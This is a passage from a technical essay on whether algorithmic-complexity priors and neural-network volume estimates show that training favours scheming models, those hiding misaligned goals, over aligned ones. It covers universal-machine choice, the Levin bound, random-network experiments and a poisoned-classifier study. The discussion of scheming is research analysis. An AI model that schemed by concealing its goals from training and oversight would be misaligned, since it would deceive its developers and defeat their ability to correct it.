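Requiring short translators between universal machines may not exclude the bad cases. When ε is 0.01, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can run the reference machine's programs with 7 extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the reference machine, the policy and ε. That takes few bits if all three are simple, and doing nothing is a very simple policy.

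Müller tried to determine which machines are natural from how easily universal machines can imitate one another. The rigged machine with the coin-flip record needs only one bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. Perhaps unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general. Müller imagines a random walk among universal machines. Each step picks a random bit and moves to the machine that behaves like the current one after reading that bit. If only one of the two bits leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that one.

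The walk always goes directly from the rigged machine to the ordinary one, because after a 0 the rigged machine can only print the record. Returning requires about a million particular bits. If the walk eventually spent a stable share of its time at each machine, rigged machines would have tiny shares. Averaging m(x) over all machines, weighted by these shares, would then give a probability for x that didn't depend on any single machine.

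Unfortunately there are no stable shares. Müller's proof builds an endless chain of universal machines. The first reads one bit and turns into an ordinary machine if the bit is 0. Otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain, which reads two bits and turns into the ordinary machine only if both are 0. The next requires three zeros, and so on. The chance that the walk never leaves the chain is

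1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.29.

So a walk that starts at the beginning of the chain has a 29% chance of never coming back. The long-run share of every machine is therefore zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

One could respond by leaving such machines out. Müller gives an example of a restricted set in which the shares settle down, where every machine resets to the same ordinary machine whenever a certain string appears in its input. But he also shows that no restricted set can be the uniquely natural one. If we relabel the machines' outputs by any computable one-to-one rule, the relabelled machines need inputs of exactly the same length to imitate one another as the originals did, so the relabelled set is just as good a candidate.

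The rule could swap the schemer's file with the aligned model's file and leave everything else unchanged. On the relabelled machine, the schemer has the complexity that the aligned model had before, and vice versa. We can't tell which of the two machines has the right labels by looking at which machines can imitate which others.

Müller concludes that every attempt to get rid of the constants must fail. The proofs cover only the random walk, and the wider claim rests on the argument about relabelling. That argument is convincing against any method that considers only how machines simulate one another. It is weaker against a method that considers what the files do when run, because swapping the two files then makes a detectable difference.

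Recent work has not found a natural machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* still starts from a standard list of machines and warns that a bad universal prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. Bauwens and colleagues consider whether a large language model could supply the probabilities, since it assigns a probability to any text and reflects a great deal of human experience. They use the idea to discuss when a coincidence is too striking to be chance, and treat it partly as science fiction. Using a language model this way would also require everyone to agree on which model to use and what data to train it on.

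### Counting small machines

Another approach avoids choosing a universal machine by running every small machine and counting the outputs. *A Computable Piece of Uncomputable Art whose Expansion May Explain the Universe* (Zenil, 2021) describes this method alongside a picture in which each pixel represents a Turing machine started on an empty tape. Darker pixels represent machines that ran for longer, and white pixels represent machines that never halt. One version of the picture covers all 7,529,536 machines with three states and two symbols. There are 14^6 of these because each machine has one of 14 possible instructions for each of the six combinations of state and symbol. Researchers can determine whether each machine of this size halts, so the usual obstacle to computing algorithmic probability doesn't arise.

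Zenil then uses the coding theorem in reverse, estimating a string's complexity from how often small machines output it. This is attractive for short strings, where compression programs are of little use.

The coding theorem concerns coin flips on a universal machine, and counting all three-state machines equally gives a different distribution. Picking one machine out of 7,529,536 takes 23 bits, so the estimated complexities can differ by at most 23 bits, and a constant of a few hundred bits could rearrange the entire ranking. Zenil acknowledges that the way programs are listed introduces its own biases. For example, listing programs in a functional language tends to produce regular patterns sooner than listing Turing machines does.

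If several simple systems ranked short strings in much the same way, that would be some evidence for simplicity realism, but it would be weak, because people chose the systems and would never have included one with a million coin flips built in. The method also can't handle anything as complex as a trained model. There are 22^10 (about 27 trillion) five-state machines, and picking out one of them takes only 45 bits. Hubinger's illustrative goals take at least a thousand bits to specify, even without the rest of the model.

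### Machines with one program per output

The choice of machine also affects whether simple outputs have many programs. Richard Friedberg showed in 1958 that one can list all the computable functions, including those that are undefined for some inputs, so that each appears exactly once. If each function's program is its position in this list, counting programs gives every function the same score.

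Friedberg's list covers everything a universal machine can compute, but no program can translate ordinary programs into it. With such a translator, one could check whether any two ordinary programs compute the same function by translating both and comparing their positions, which no general method can do.

Bauwens and colleagues prove a similar result for machines that print strings and on which extending a program never changes its output. They show that if such a machine can match any program of any other such machine with one at most a fixed number of bits longer, then some output has at least two programs, neither of which is an extension of the other. Suppose instead that every output had only one program, apart from extensions. Once the machine has printed 2^n different outputs, each occupies its own interval between 0 and 1, and finding a shorter program for an output can only make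 its interval grow. The neighbouring intervals limit that growth, and with 2^n intervals, at least one must have so little room that its output will never have a program much shorter than n bits.

A program can find that output, however, given only n. If n is a million, the program needs 39 bits for n plus some fixed instructions, which contradicts the assumption that the output needs about a million bits. A machine with one program per output therefore can't match the others using only a fixed number of extra bits.

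Having a second program somewhere is a long way from having exponentially many. Bauwens and colleagues describe an example, suggested by J. Miller, of a machine on which every output x has exactly one program of each length K(x) + 1, K(x) + 2 and so on, where K is the complexity on an ordinary machine. Its shortest programs are only one bit longer than the ordinary ones. The weights of all the programs for x add up to

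2^(−K(x)−1) + 2^(−K(x)−2) + … = 2^(−K(x)),

exactly twice the weight of the shortest. On this machine, the gap in the coding theorem is one bit for every output, and ranking by coin-flip probability is the same as ranking by shortest program.

Yet counting complete programs of a given length doesn't favor simple outputs on this machine. Among programs of exactly 10,000 bits, an output with a complexity of 100 has one program, and so does an output with a complexity of 9,000. The simple output has no padded copies of its program because the machine can't run another machine's programs behind a fixed prefix. For each output, it only has some program of nearly the same length as the other machine's. If a fixed prefix did work, we could use it to run a machine that accepts junk, and the simple output would regain its huge number of padded copies. So a counting argument that treats all programs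 of some length as equally likely needs a machine that has both short programs and fixed prefixes for running other machines' programs.

### Choosing a machine to match machine learning

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Hubinger proposes picking a prior that matches machine learning, which is a sensible way to exclude some machines. For example, a machine that made memorising 992 addition problems simpler than learning to add would poorly describe networks that do learn to add.

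Evidence about generalisation can't exclude a universal machine that reserves a short code for a particular goal. Suppose some machine perfectly matches how machine learning generalises on addition, translation and every other task that researchers have measured. We can build two variants of it, one that reserves the code 0 for a schemer's goal and one that reserves it for the intended goal. When the input starts with 1, both variants run the rest of it on the original machine. Every ordinary program is therefore one bit longer on both variants, and comparisons among them stay the same. A capable schemer and an aligned model would both generalise well on the measured tasks, so the two variants fit the evidence as well as the original does but lead to opposite conclusions about scheming.

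Leike and Hutter pointed out that we need a reference machine to decide which machines are simple. Calling the original machine more natural than the variants because it has no special code expresses a preference for simple machines, so it also depends on a reference machine.

Matching the machine to training also invites Belrose and Pope's objection that "simple" then just means "likely". A fact that Hutter lists among the basic properties of K makes this exact. For any computable probability distribution P,

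K(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) + K(P) + a constant.

Let P be the distribution of models that training produces. If we build P into the machine, programs no longer need to describe P, and each model gets a program only a bit or two longer than −log2 of its probability. Suppose training produces a certain schemer with probability 2^(−40) and a certain aligned model with probability 2^(−60). On this machine they have programs of at most about 42 and 62 bits. The 20-bit difference comes from the probabilities, so the schemer's greater simplicity on this machine can't explain why training is more likely to produce it.

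The objection is decisive against someone who matches the machine to training completely, including goals. It is weaker against someone who chooses a machine from evidence about other things and then uses it to predict goals, because that prediction could be wrong. But choosing between the variants with reserved codes requires evidence that includes cases where training left the goal open and researchers could find out which goal the network adopted.

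## Whether the result carries over to neural networks

On a universal machine, the first half of the coding theorem, that a simple output has many programs, is easy to prove. The second half, that an output with many programs is simple, is harder. For a neural network of fixed size, a few lines are enough to prove the second half, that any function produced by many parameter settings is simple. The first half, that a simple function has many parameter settings, is false in general, but the arguments about schemers depend on it.

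### Programs of a fixed size

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose objected that deep learning adjusts the parameters of one circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, rather than searching over Turing machines or circuits of different lengths. Belrose concluded that priors over programs, including the speed prior, don't apply to neural networks at all. Hubinger replied that one can easily restrict the formalism to algorithms of a fixed size. He used program complexity because it is simple to reason about, and thought it got some important facts about generalisation right and others badly wrong.

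Belrose asked for an example of such a restriction, and Bushnaq (2025) later worked one out in *From SLT to AIT*. He gives equal weight to all strings of exactly T bits and runs them on a universal machine with limited memory that always stops after t steps. Simple programs keep their advantage because they leave more of the T bits free to vary. So Hubinger is right that a fixed size and a time limit don't by themselves remove the preference for simplicity.

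Part of Belrose's objection still applies when the size is fixed. Every string in Bushnaq's count is an input to a universal machine, whereas a network's parameters are numbers in a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. There is generally no point in that sequence after which the remaining parameters stop mattering.

The running time is less fixed than Belrose's description suggests. A language model that writes out intermediate steps runs its network again for every token, so a hard problem can get more computation than an easy one. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, cites several proofs that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can carry out any computation this way. But a network's ability to run every program doesn't imply that networks with random parameters behave like random programs.

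### Many settings imply a short description

Suppose an architecture has n one-bit parameters. Each of the 2^n parameter settings produces a table f of the network's outputs on a fixed, finite set of inputs. Let P(f) be the share of settings that produce f. The network finishes in a known number of steps under every setting, so a program can try them all and calculate P(f) exactly.

Unlike the decoder for a universal machine, which had only rising estimates of m(x), a decoder here knows all the shares before it assigns any codewords. It can give each table a codeword of −log2 P(f) bits, rounded up. The weights of these codewords add up to at most 1, so by Kraft's inequality they all fit. A program that contains a description of the architecture can rebuild the list, read a codeword and print the table. Hence

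K(f) ≤ −log2 P(f) + K(A) + a constant,

where A is the architecture, including its number of parameters and the set of inputs.

For example, suppose a network has a million one-bit parameters, and 2^999,900 of its settings compute the same function. Their share of all settings is 2^(−100), so the function's codeword has 100 bits. If the architecture takes 3,000 bits to describe, the function has a program of about 3,100 bits plus the constant.

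This argument works for any computable map from settings to outputs, not just neural networks. It also works if the settings aren't equally likely, as when developers draw a network's initial parameters from a bell curve, provided that K(A) includes the description of the distribution. The result is often called the Levin bound. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (Alaskandarani and Dingle, 2022) uses a practical version in which a compression measure replaces K and two adjustable constants fit the bound to the map.

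### Is the bound vacuous?

Carlsmith, relying on a summary he had read, calls the Levin bound "fairly vacuous". We assign shorter codewords to more probable outcomes, so "simple" again just means "likely". This works for any distribution, and Carlsmith doesn't see what we learn from it about a particular one.

Joar Skalse, who worked with Chris Mingard on how networks generalise, had answered an earlier version of this charge in an online discussion. He agreed that the argument is very general but denied that it is empty, because some learning methods don't meet its conditions. The conditions are that many settings produce the same function, that the map from settings to functions favours some functions over others, and that this map is simple compared with the functions it produces.

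The last condition gives the bound its content. Suppose half the settings of the network with the 3,000-bit architecture produced one particular patternless table of a million entries. The bound rules this out, because the table would then have a program of about 3,001 bits plus the constant, and a patternless table that size has no program that short. One could rig a distribution to favour that table, but describing the distribution would take about a million bits.

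Carlsmith's charge is fair for functions simpler than the architecture. If K(f) is below 3,000, the upper limit on P(f) is greater than 1, so it excludes nothing. Treating the architecture as side information removes the 3,000 bits, but then simplicity is measured relative to the architecture, and a function could count as simple merely because the architecture makes it common. The estimates of how much schemers save on their goals were between zero and a few hundred bits, which is within the range where the charge applies.

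Skalse also conceded that the bound doesn't capture the mechanism. The bound applies in the same way to convolutional networks, which developers use mainly for images, and to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, even though their biases differ in important ways.

### Simple outputs that are rare

On a universal machine, every output x has a share of at least 2^(−K(x)), because the machine runs the shortest program for x and ignores any bits after it. Neural networks have no such guaranteed minimum. One example is a single artificial neuron with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. It calculates w1x1 + w2x2 + b and outputs 1 if the result is above zero, and 0 otherwise. If w1, w2 and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings.

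| Function | Outputs for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0000 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 1111 | 4 |
| 1 only if both inputs are 1 | 0001 | 1 |
| 0 only if both inputs are 1 | 1110 | 0 |
| 1 only if the inputs differ | 0110 | 0 |

Ten other functions have one setting each, and the sixteenth, 1001, has none. The constant functions are the most common, as one might hope. But 1110 never appears, even though it is 0001 with the outputs flipped and so hardly more complicated.

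A wider range of parameters would produce 1110, but none can produce 0110. That function requires w1 + b and w2 + b to be above zero, and b and w1 + w2 + b to be at most zero. Adding the first two gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, so w1 + w2 + b is greater than −b. Since −b is at least zero, w1 + w2 + b must be above zero, which contradicts the requirement that it be at most zero.

A second layer of neurons solves this particular problem, but any fixed network will have others. For example, a very short program can apply a scrambling rule to its input a trillion times, but a network with a hundred layers presumably can't do so in one pass, whatever its parameters.

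Alaskandarani and Dingle find that rare simple outputs are the norm. They examined four datasets: the 30-bit outputs of a finite-state transducer (a very limited kind of computer), the predicted folding of a million random RNA sequences, the shapes of polynomial curves with random coefficients, and World Bank time series reduced to 16 bits. Complex outputs were always improbable, while simple ones ranged from the most common to nearly the rarest. For the transducer, some outputs at almost every level of complexity had probabilities as low as about one in 100 million.

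In the World Bank data, each bit records whether a value is above or below the average for its series. A run of zeros followed by a run of ones was about a thousand times as common as a run of ones with a single zero in the middle, although the compression measure gave both the same complexity. Any steadily growing quantity produces the first pattern, while the second requires one extreme dip in an otherwise flat series, which is easy to describe but rare.

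When Alaskandarani and Dingle drew pairs of outputs in proportion to their probability, the simpler one was more probable in 78% to 82% of cases. When they instead gave every output an equal chance of being drawn, the figure for the transducer fell from 79% to 63%. Guessing would give 50%. The other three figures fell less, but Alaskandarani and Dingle regard them as overestimates because the sampling had missed many rare outputs.

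Random draws do better because they seldom produce rare outputs. The values of 2^(−K(x)) for all outputs add up to at most 1, so all the outputs whose probability is at least d bits below 2^(−K(x)) have a combined probability of at most 2^(−d). A random setting therefore has less than one chance in 900,000 of producing a function that is 20 bits rarer than its complexity suggests. This bound applies to functions produced by a random draw, but the schemers and aligned models in these arguments are functions we thought of first, so it doesn't apply to them.

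Alaskandarani and Dingle consider rare simple outputs a more serious problem for applied work than the choice of universal machine, because the machine constant becomes unimportant for very complex outputs, while rare simple outputs persist. In the dispute about scheming, the constant matters too, because the goals differ so little in complexity.

### Why both sides need the missing half

In the version of Hubinger's example with a zero-filled schemer, the schemer's goal took 1,069 bits and the aligned goal took 1,500. If we treat the architecture and the shared parts of the models as side information, then by the Levin bound the schemer's share is at most a constant times 2^(−1,069), and the aligned model's share is at most the same constant times 2^(−1,500). The schemer's upper limit is higher by a factor of 2^431, but its actual share could be 2^(−5,000), or zero.

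To show that the schemer is more common, one would need a lower limit on its share that exceeds the aligned model's upper limit, and only the missing half could supply that lower limit. An argument that aligned models are more common would also need a lower limit on their share. If the intended goal were as simple as predicting the next token, the upper limit on the aligned model's share would rise, but few settings or none might produce that model.

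One can use the bound in the opposite direction. If a measurement showed that a very large share of settings produced some aligned model, that model would have to be simple. One could also try to show that schemers are too complex to be common, but this would require a lower limit on their complexity, and no particular file of that size can be proved to be complex.

### Experiments with random networks

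*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis found that networks with random parameters produce simple functions exponentially more often than complex ones. In 2021 Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis compared ordinary training with SGD to drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. To a first approximation, both methods gave each function the same probability, across many datasets and architectures. If this holds for much larger models, training resembles a random draw from the parameter settings that fit the data, as counting arguments require.

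The 2025 study uses functions that turn seven bits into one. Each is a table of 128 entries, so there are 2^128 of them. Mingard and colleagues drew the parameters of a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv measure, which is based on repeated patterns in the table, as many file compressors are. This measure does not depend on which functions the network favours, so Carlsmith finds such experiments more substantive than the Levin bound.

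The probability that a random network produced a particular function roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions roughly doubles with each bit, so a random network was about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the preference by drawing the parameters from a bell curve eight times as wide. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but this was no longer enough to offset the growing number of complex functions. They trained 1,000 networks of each kind on 64 of the 128 entries and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker preference did much worse when the correct function was simple, and both kinds did badly when it was complex. A learner that picked uniformly at random among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

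An earlier version of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), also describes the tests on images. The researchers trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. Here too, widening the bell curve made random networks more complex and trained networks worse at classifying new images. But these systems were too big for the full calculation that had predicted the results for seven-bit functions.

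The exact rate of decline matters for Hubinger's count. In his example, the 10,000 free bits in a schemer's goal cancelled because each one doubled the number of schemers and halved the weight of each. Suppose instead that each bit divides the weight by 2^r. Schemers as a class then outweigh the aligned program by

2^(500r + 10,000(1 − r)).

With r = 1 this is 2^500, as before. With r = 0.9 it is 2^1,450, and with r = 1.1 the aligned program is favored by a factor of 2^450. On a universal machine, the zero-filled schemer would reverse that last result because its program is so short. We can't count on that reversal in a network, where a short program doesn't guarantee a large share. The experiments suggest that r is close to 1 for tables of 128 entries, but they can't show that it is within 10% of 1 for the goals of a large language model.

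Networks also have biases other than the one towards simplicity. In an article for the University of Oxford, Louis writes that the finding is too broad to explain why some architectures do better than others on particular data. The 2023 version adds that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from biases well beyond simplicity. A bias towards goals that were prominent in training, for example, could easily outweigh a difference of a few dozen bits.

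### The volume around a trained network

For networks larger than these, no feasible number of random draws would hit the function of interest. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead start from a trained network. They pick a random direction in parameter space and move along it until the network's predictions differ from the original by a small fixed amount. They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the volume in which the network behaves almost the same. Weighting this volume by the distribution that developers use to initialise the network turns it into a probability.

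A few directions extend much further than the rest and account for most of the volume, but a random sample nearly always misses them, so the simple estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by favouring directions in which the predictions change slowly. They identify these directions from records that the training algorithm already keeps.

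Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of one in 10^360,000,000 for Pythia 31M, a small language model. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million parameters. But storing every parameter as a 32-bit number takes only about a billion bits, and a short program can run the model from that file. So either the model is about 200 million bits rarer than its complexity would suggest, or the estimate is still far too low. They acknowledge that they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth.

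Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other, meaning that they also rewarded it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still did well on its ordinary training images but generalised worse. By the end of training, the volume around it was smaller than around the normal one. The difference appeared even when they measured volume on the ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

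This fits the Levin bound, since a network that has learned extra wrong answers should be more complex and so have a smaller volume. It also suggests that measuring volume can reveal a difference that doesn't show in behaviour, and Scherlis and Belrose hope that the method will eventually help to detect scheming. But a schemer doesn't have to memorise wrong answers, so we can't infer that its volume would also be smaller. Neither Scherlis and Belrose nor Mingard and colleagues measured a schemer or compared one with an aligned model that behaved the same way in training.

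Such a comparison would be hard with this method. An error of a million orders of magnitude is more than three million bits, whereas the disputed gap between the goals is perhaps 50 or 500 bits. The errors for two similar networks might largely cancel, but nobody could rely on that without a way to check. The method also measures only the region around one setting. A class of models could occupy many separate regions, and a counting argument depends on their combined size.

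### Bushnaq's bound

Bushnaq asks what the volume implies about a network's predictions. He considers an idealised learner that starts with a uniform distribution over a box of parameter values and updates it by Bayes's rule. Choose any setting w in the box, and let 2^(−C) be the share of the box whose predictions match those of w on every possible input, within a tolerance of ε bits. Bushnaq proves that over N examples, the learner's total error in bits is at most

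C + Nε + the total error of w.

The proof uses the fact that the learner's probability for the correct answers is an average over the whole box. The matching region makes up 2^(−C) of the box, and each setting in it gives those answers at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w does. The average is therefore at least 2^(−C) · 2^(−Nε) times the probability under w, and taking −log2 gives the bound. The proof does not require later inputs to resemble earlier ones, so the bound still holds when a model is used in situations unlike its training.

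C has the same role here that program length has in the bound for Solomonoff's method. If C were itself a program length, learning with networks would just be learning with programs in another language. Bushnaq splits this idea into two conjectures. The first is roughly that a function with a large volume has a short program on a universal machine with enough time and memory. He expects something like it to be true, and it closely resembles the Levin bound. The second is the missing converse, that a function with a short and fast program also has a large volume. He thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network is broad enough to include families of polynomials, and he doubts that random polynomials act much like random programs.

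Transformers that write out intermediate steps are more promising, because they can imitate a universal machine. One could use some of the parameters to imitate the machine, store a program in others and leave the rest free. But the free parameters must not disturb the computation, whatever values they take. Bushnaq found this difficult to arrange, and his attempts kept multiplying the program's length by some factor greater than 1.

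Even a small factor would ruin the comparison between schemers and aligned models. If the world model and search procedure they share take a billion bits, a factor of 1.01 lowers the guaranteed share of either model by ten million bits. The 431-bit difference between their goals would then not affect what one could prove. Even translating between universal machines, which adds only a fixed number of bits, caused problems.

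Bushnaq had been more optimistic a few months earlier, in February 2025, when his sketch *Proof idea* treated the equivalence between learning with networks and learning with time-limited programs as an immediate consequence of five other claims. A commenter objected that program length enters Solomonoff's theory only through the choice of prior. The error bound holds for any prior, so proving it for networks doesn't connect networks with program length. Bushnaq's second conjecture, which came later, states what that connection would require.

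Real training isn't Bayesian, either. Bushnaq mentions the parity problem, in which the answer depends on whether certain input bits contain an odd number of ones. The rule is extremely short and a Bayesian learner can find it, but SGD can't. So a schemer or an aligned model could be simple, occupy a large volume and still be hard for training to reach.

### The smallest network for a function

Musat has proved a result that works in both directions, but for a different quantity. Developers usually train networks with weight decay, which steadily pulls the parameters towards zero. Musat asks how small a network's parameters can be, in total, if it has to compute a given function f. The network is a transformer that applies the same layer over and over and can keep extending its working memory. All its parameters are multiples of some fixed step. Measured in those steps, the smallest possible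 total is close to

K(f) / log2 K(f),

in the sense that the ratio between the two approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

If every parameter is either zero or one step in size, the total is the number N of nonzero parameters. A program can describe the network by listing the positions of the nonzero parameters, which takes about log2 N bits each, so a function with a small network has a short program. For the converse, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zero and nonzero parameters, and the transformer runs it. A function with a short program therefore has a small network, which is the kind of guarantee that is missing for volume.

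The guarantee is too imprecise to distinguish two similar goals. The formula gives about 50,000 nonzero parameters for a function with a complexity of a million bits, and only about 23 more for a function that is 500 bits more complex. A 1% deviation from the formula would be about 500 parameters, and the theorem gives no complexity above which the deviation is guaranteed to be smaller than that.

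The theorem is also about the best network for a function, not how many networks compute it. Musat shows that with a well-chosen amount of weight decay, the best solution to the training problem compresses the data about as well as the most probable function under a universal prior. This lends some support to the scenario in which training always finds the simplest model that fits, provided training reaches the best solution. It gives little support to counting arguments. Musat's preliminary investigation suggests that the usual distributions over parameters, taken as a whole, are unlikely to match the universal prior.

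Developers could instead build the preference for short programs into training. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* proves that transformers have training objectives whose best solution compresses any dataset optimally, up to an additive constant, as the limits on the model's size and running time grow. Developers would have to adopt such an objective deliberately, and the constant would again have to be smaller than the gap between the goals.
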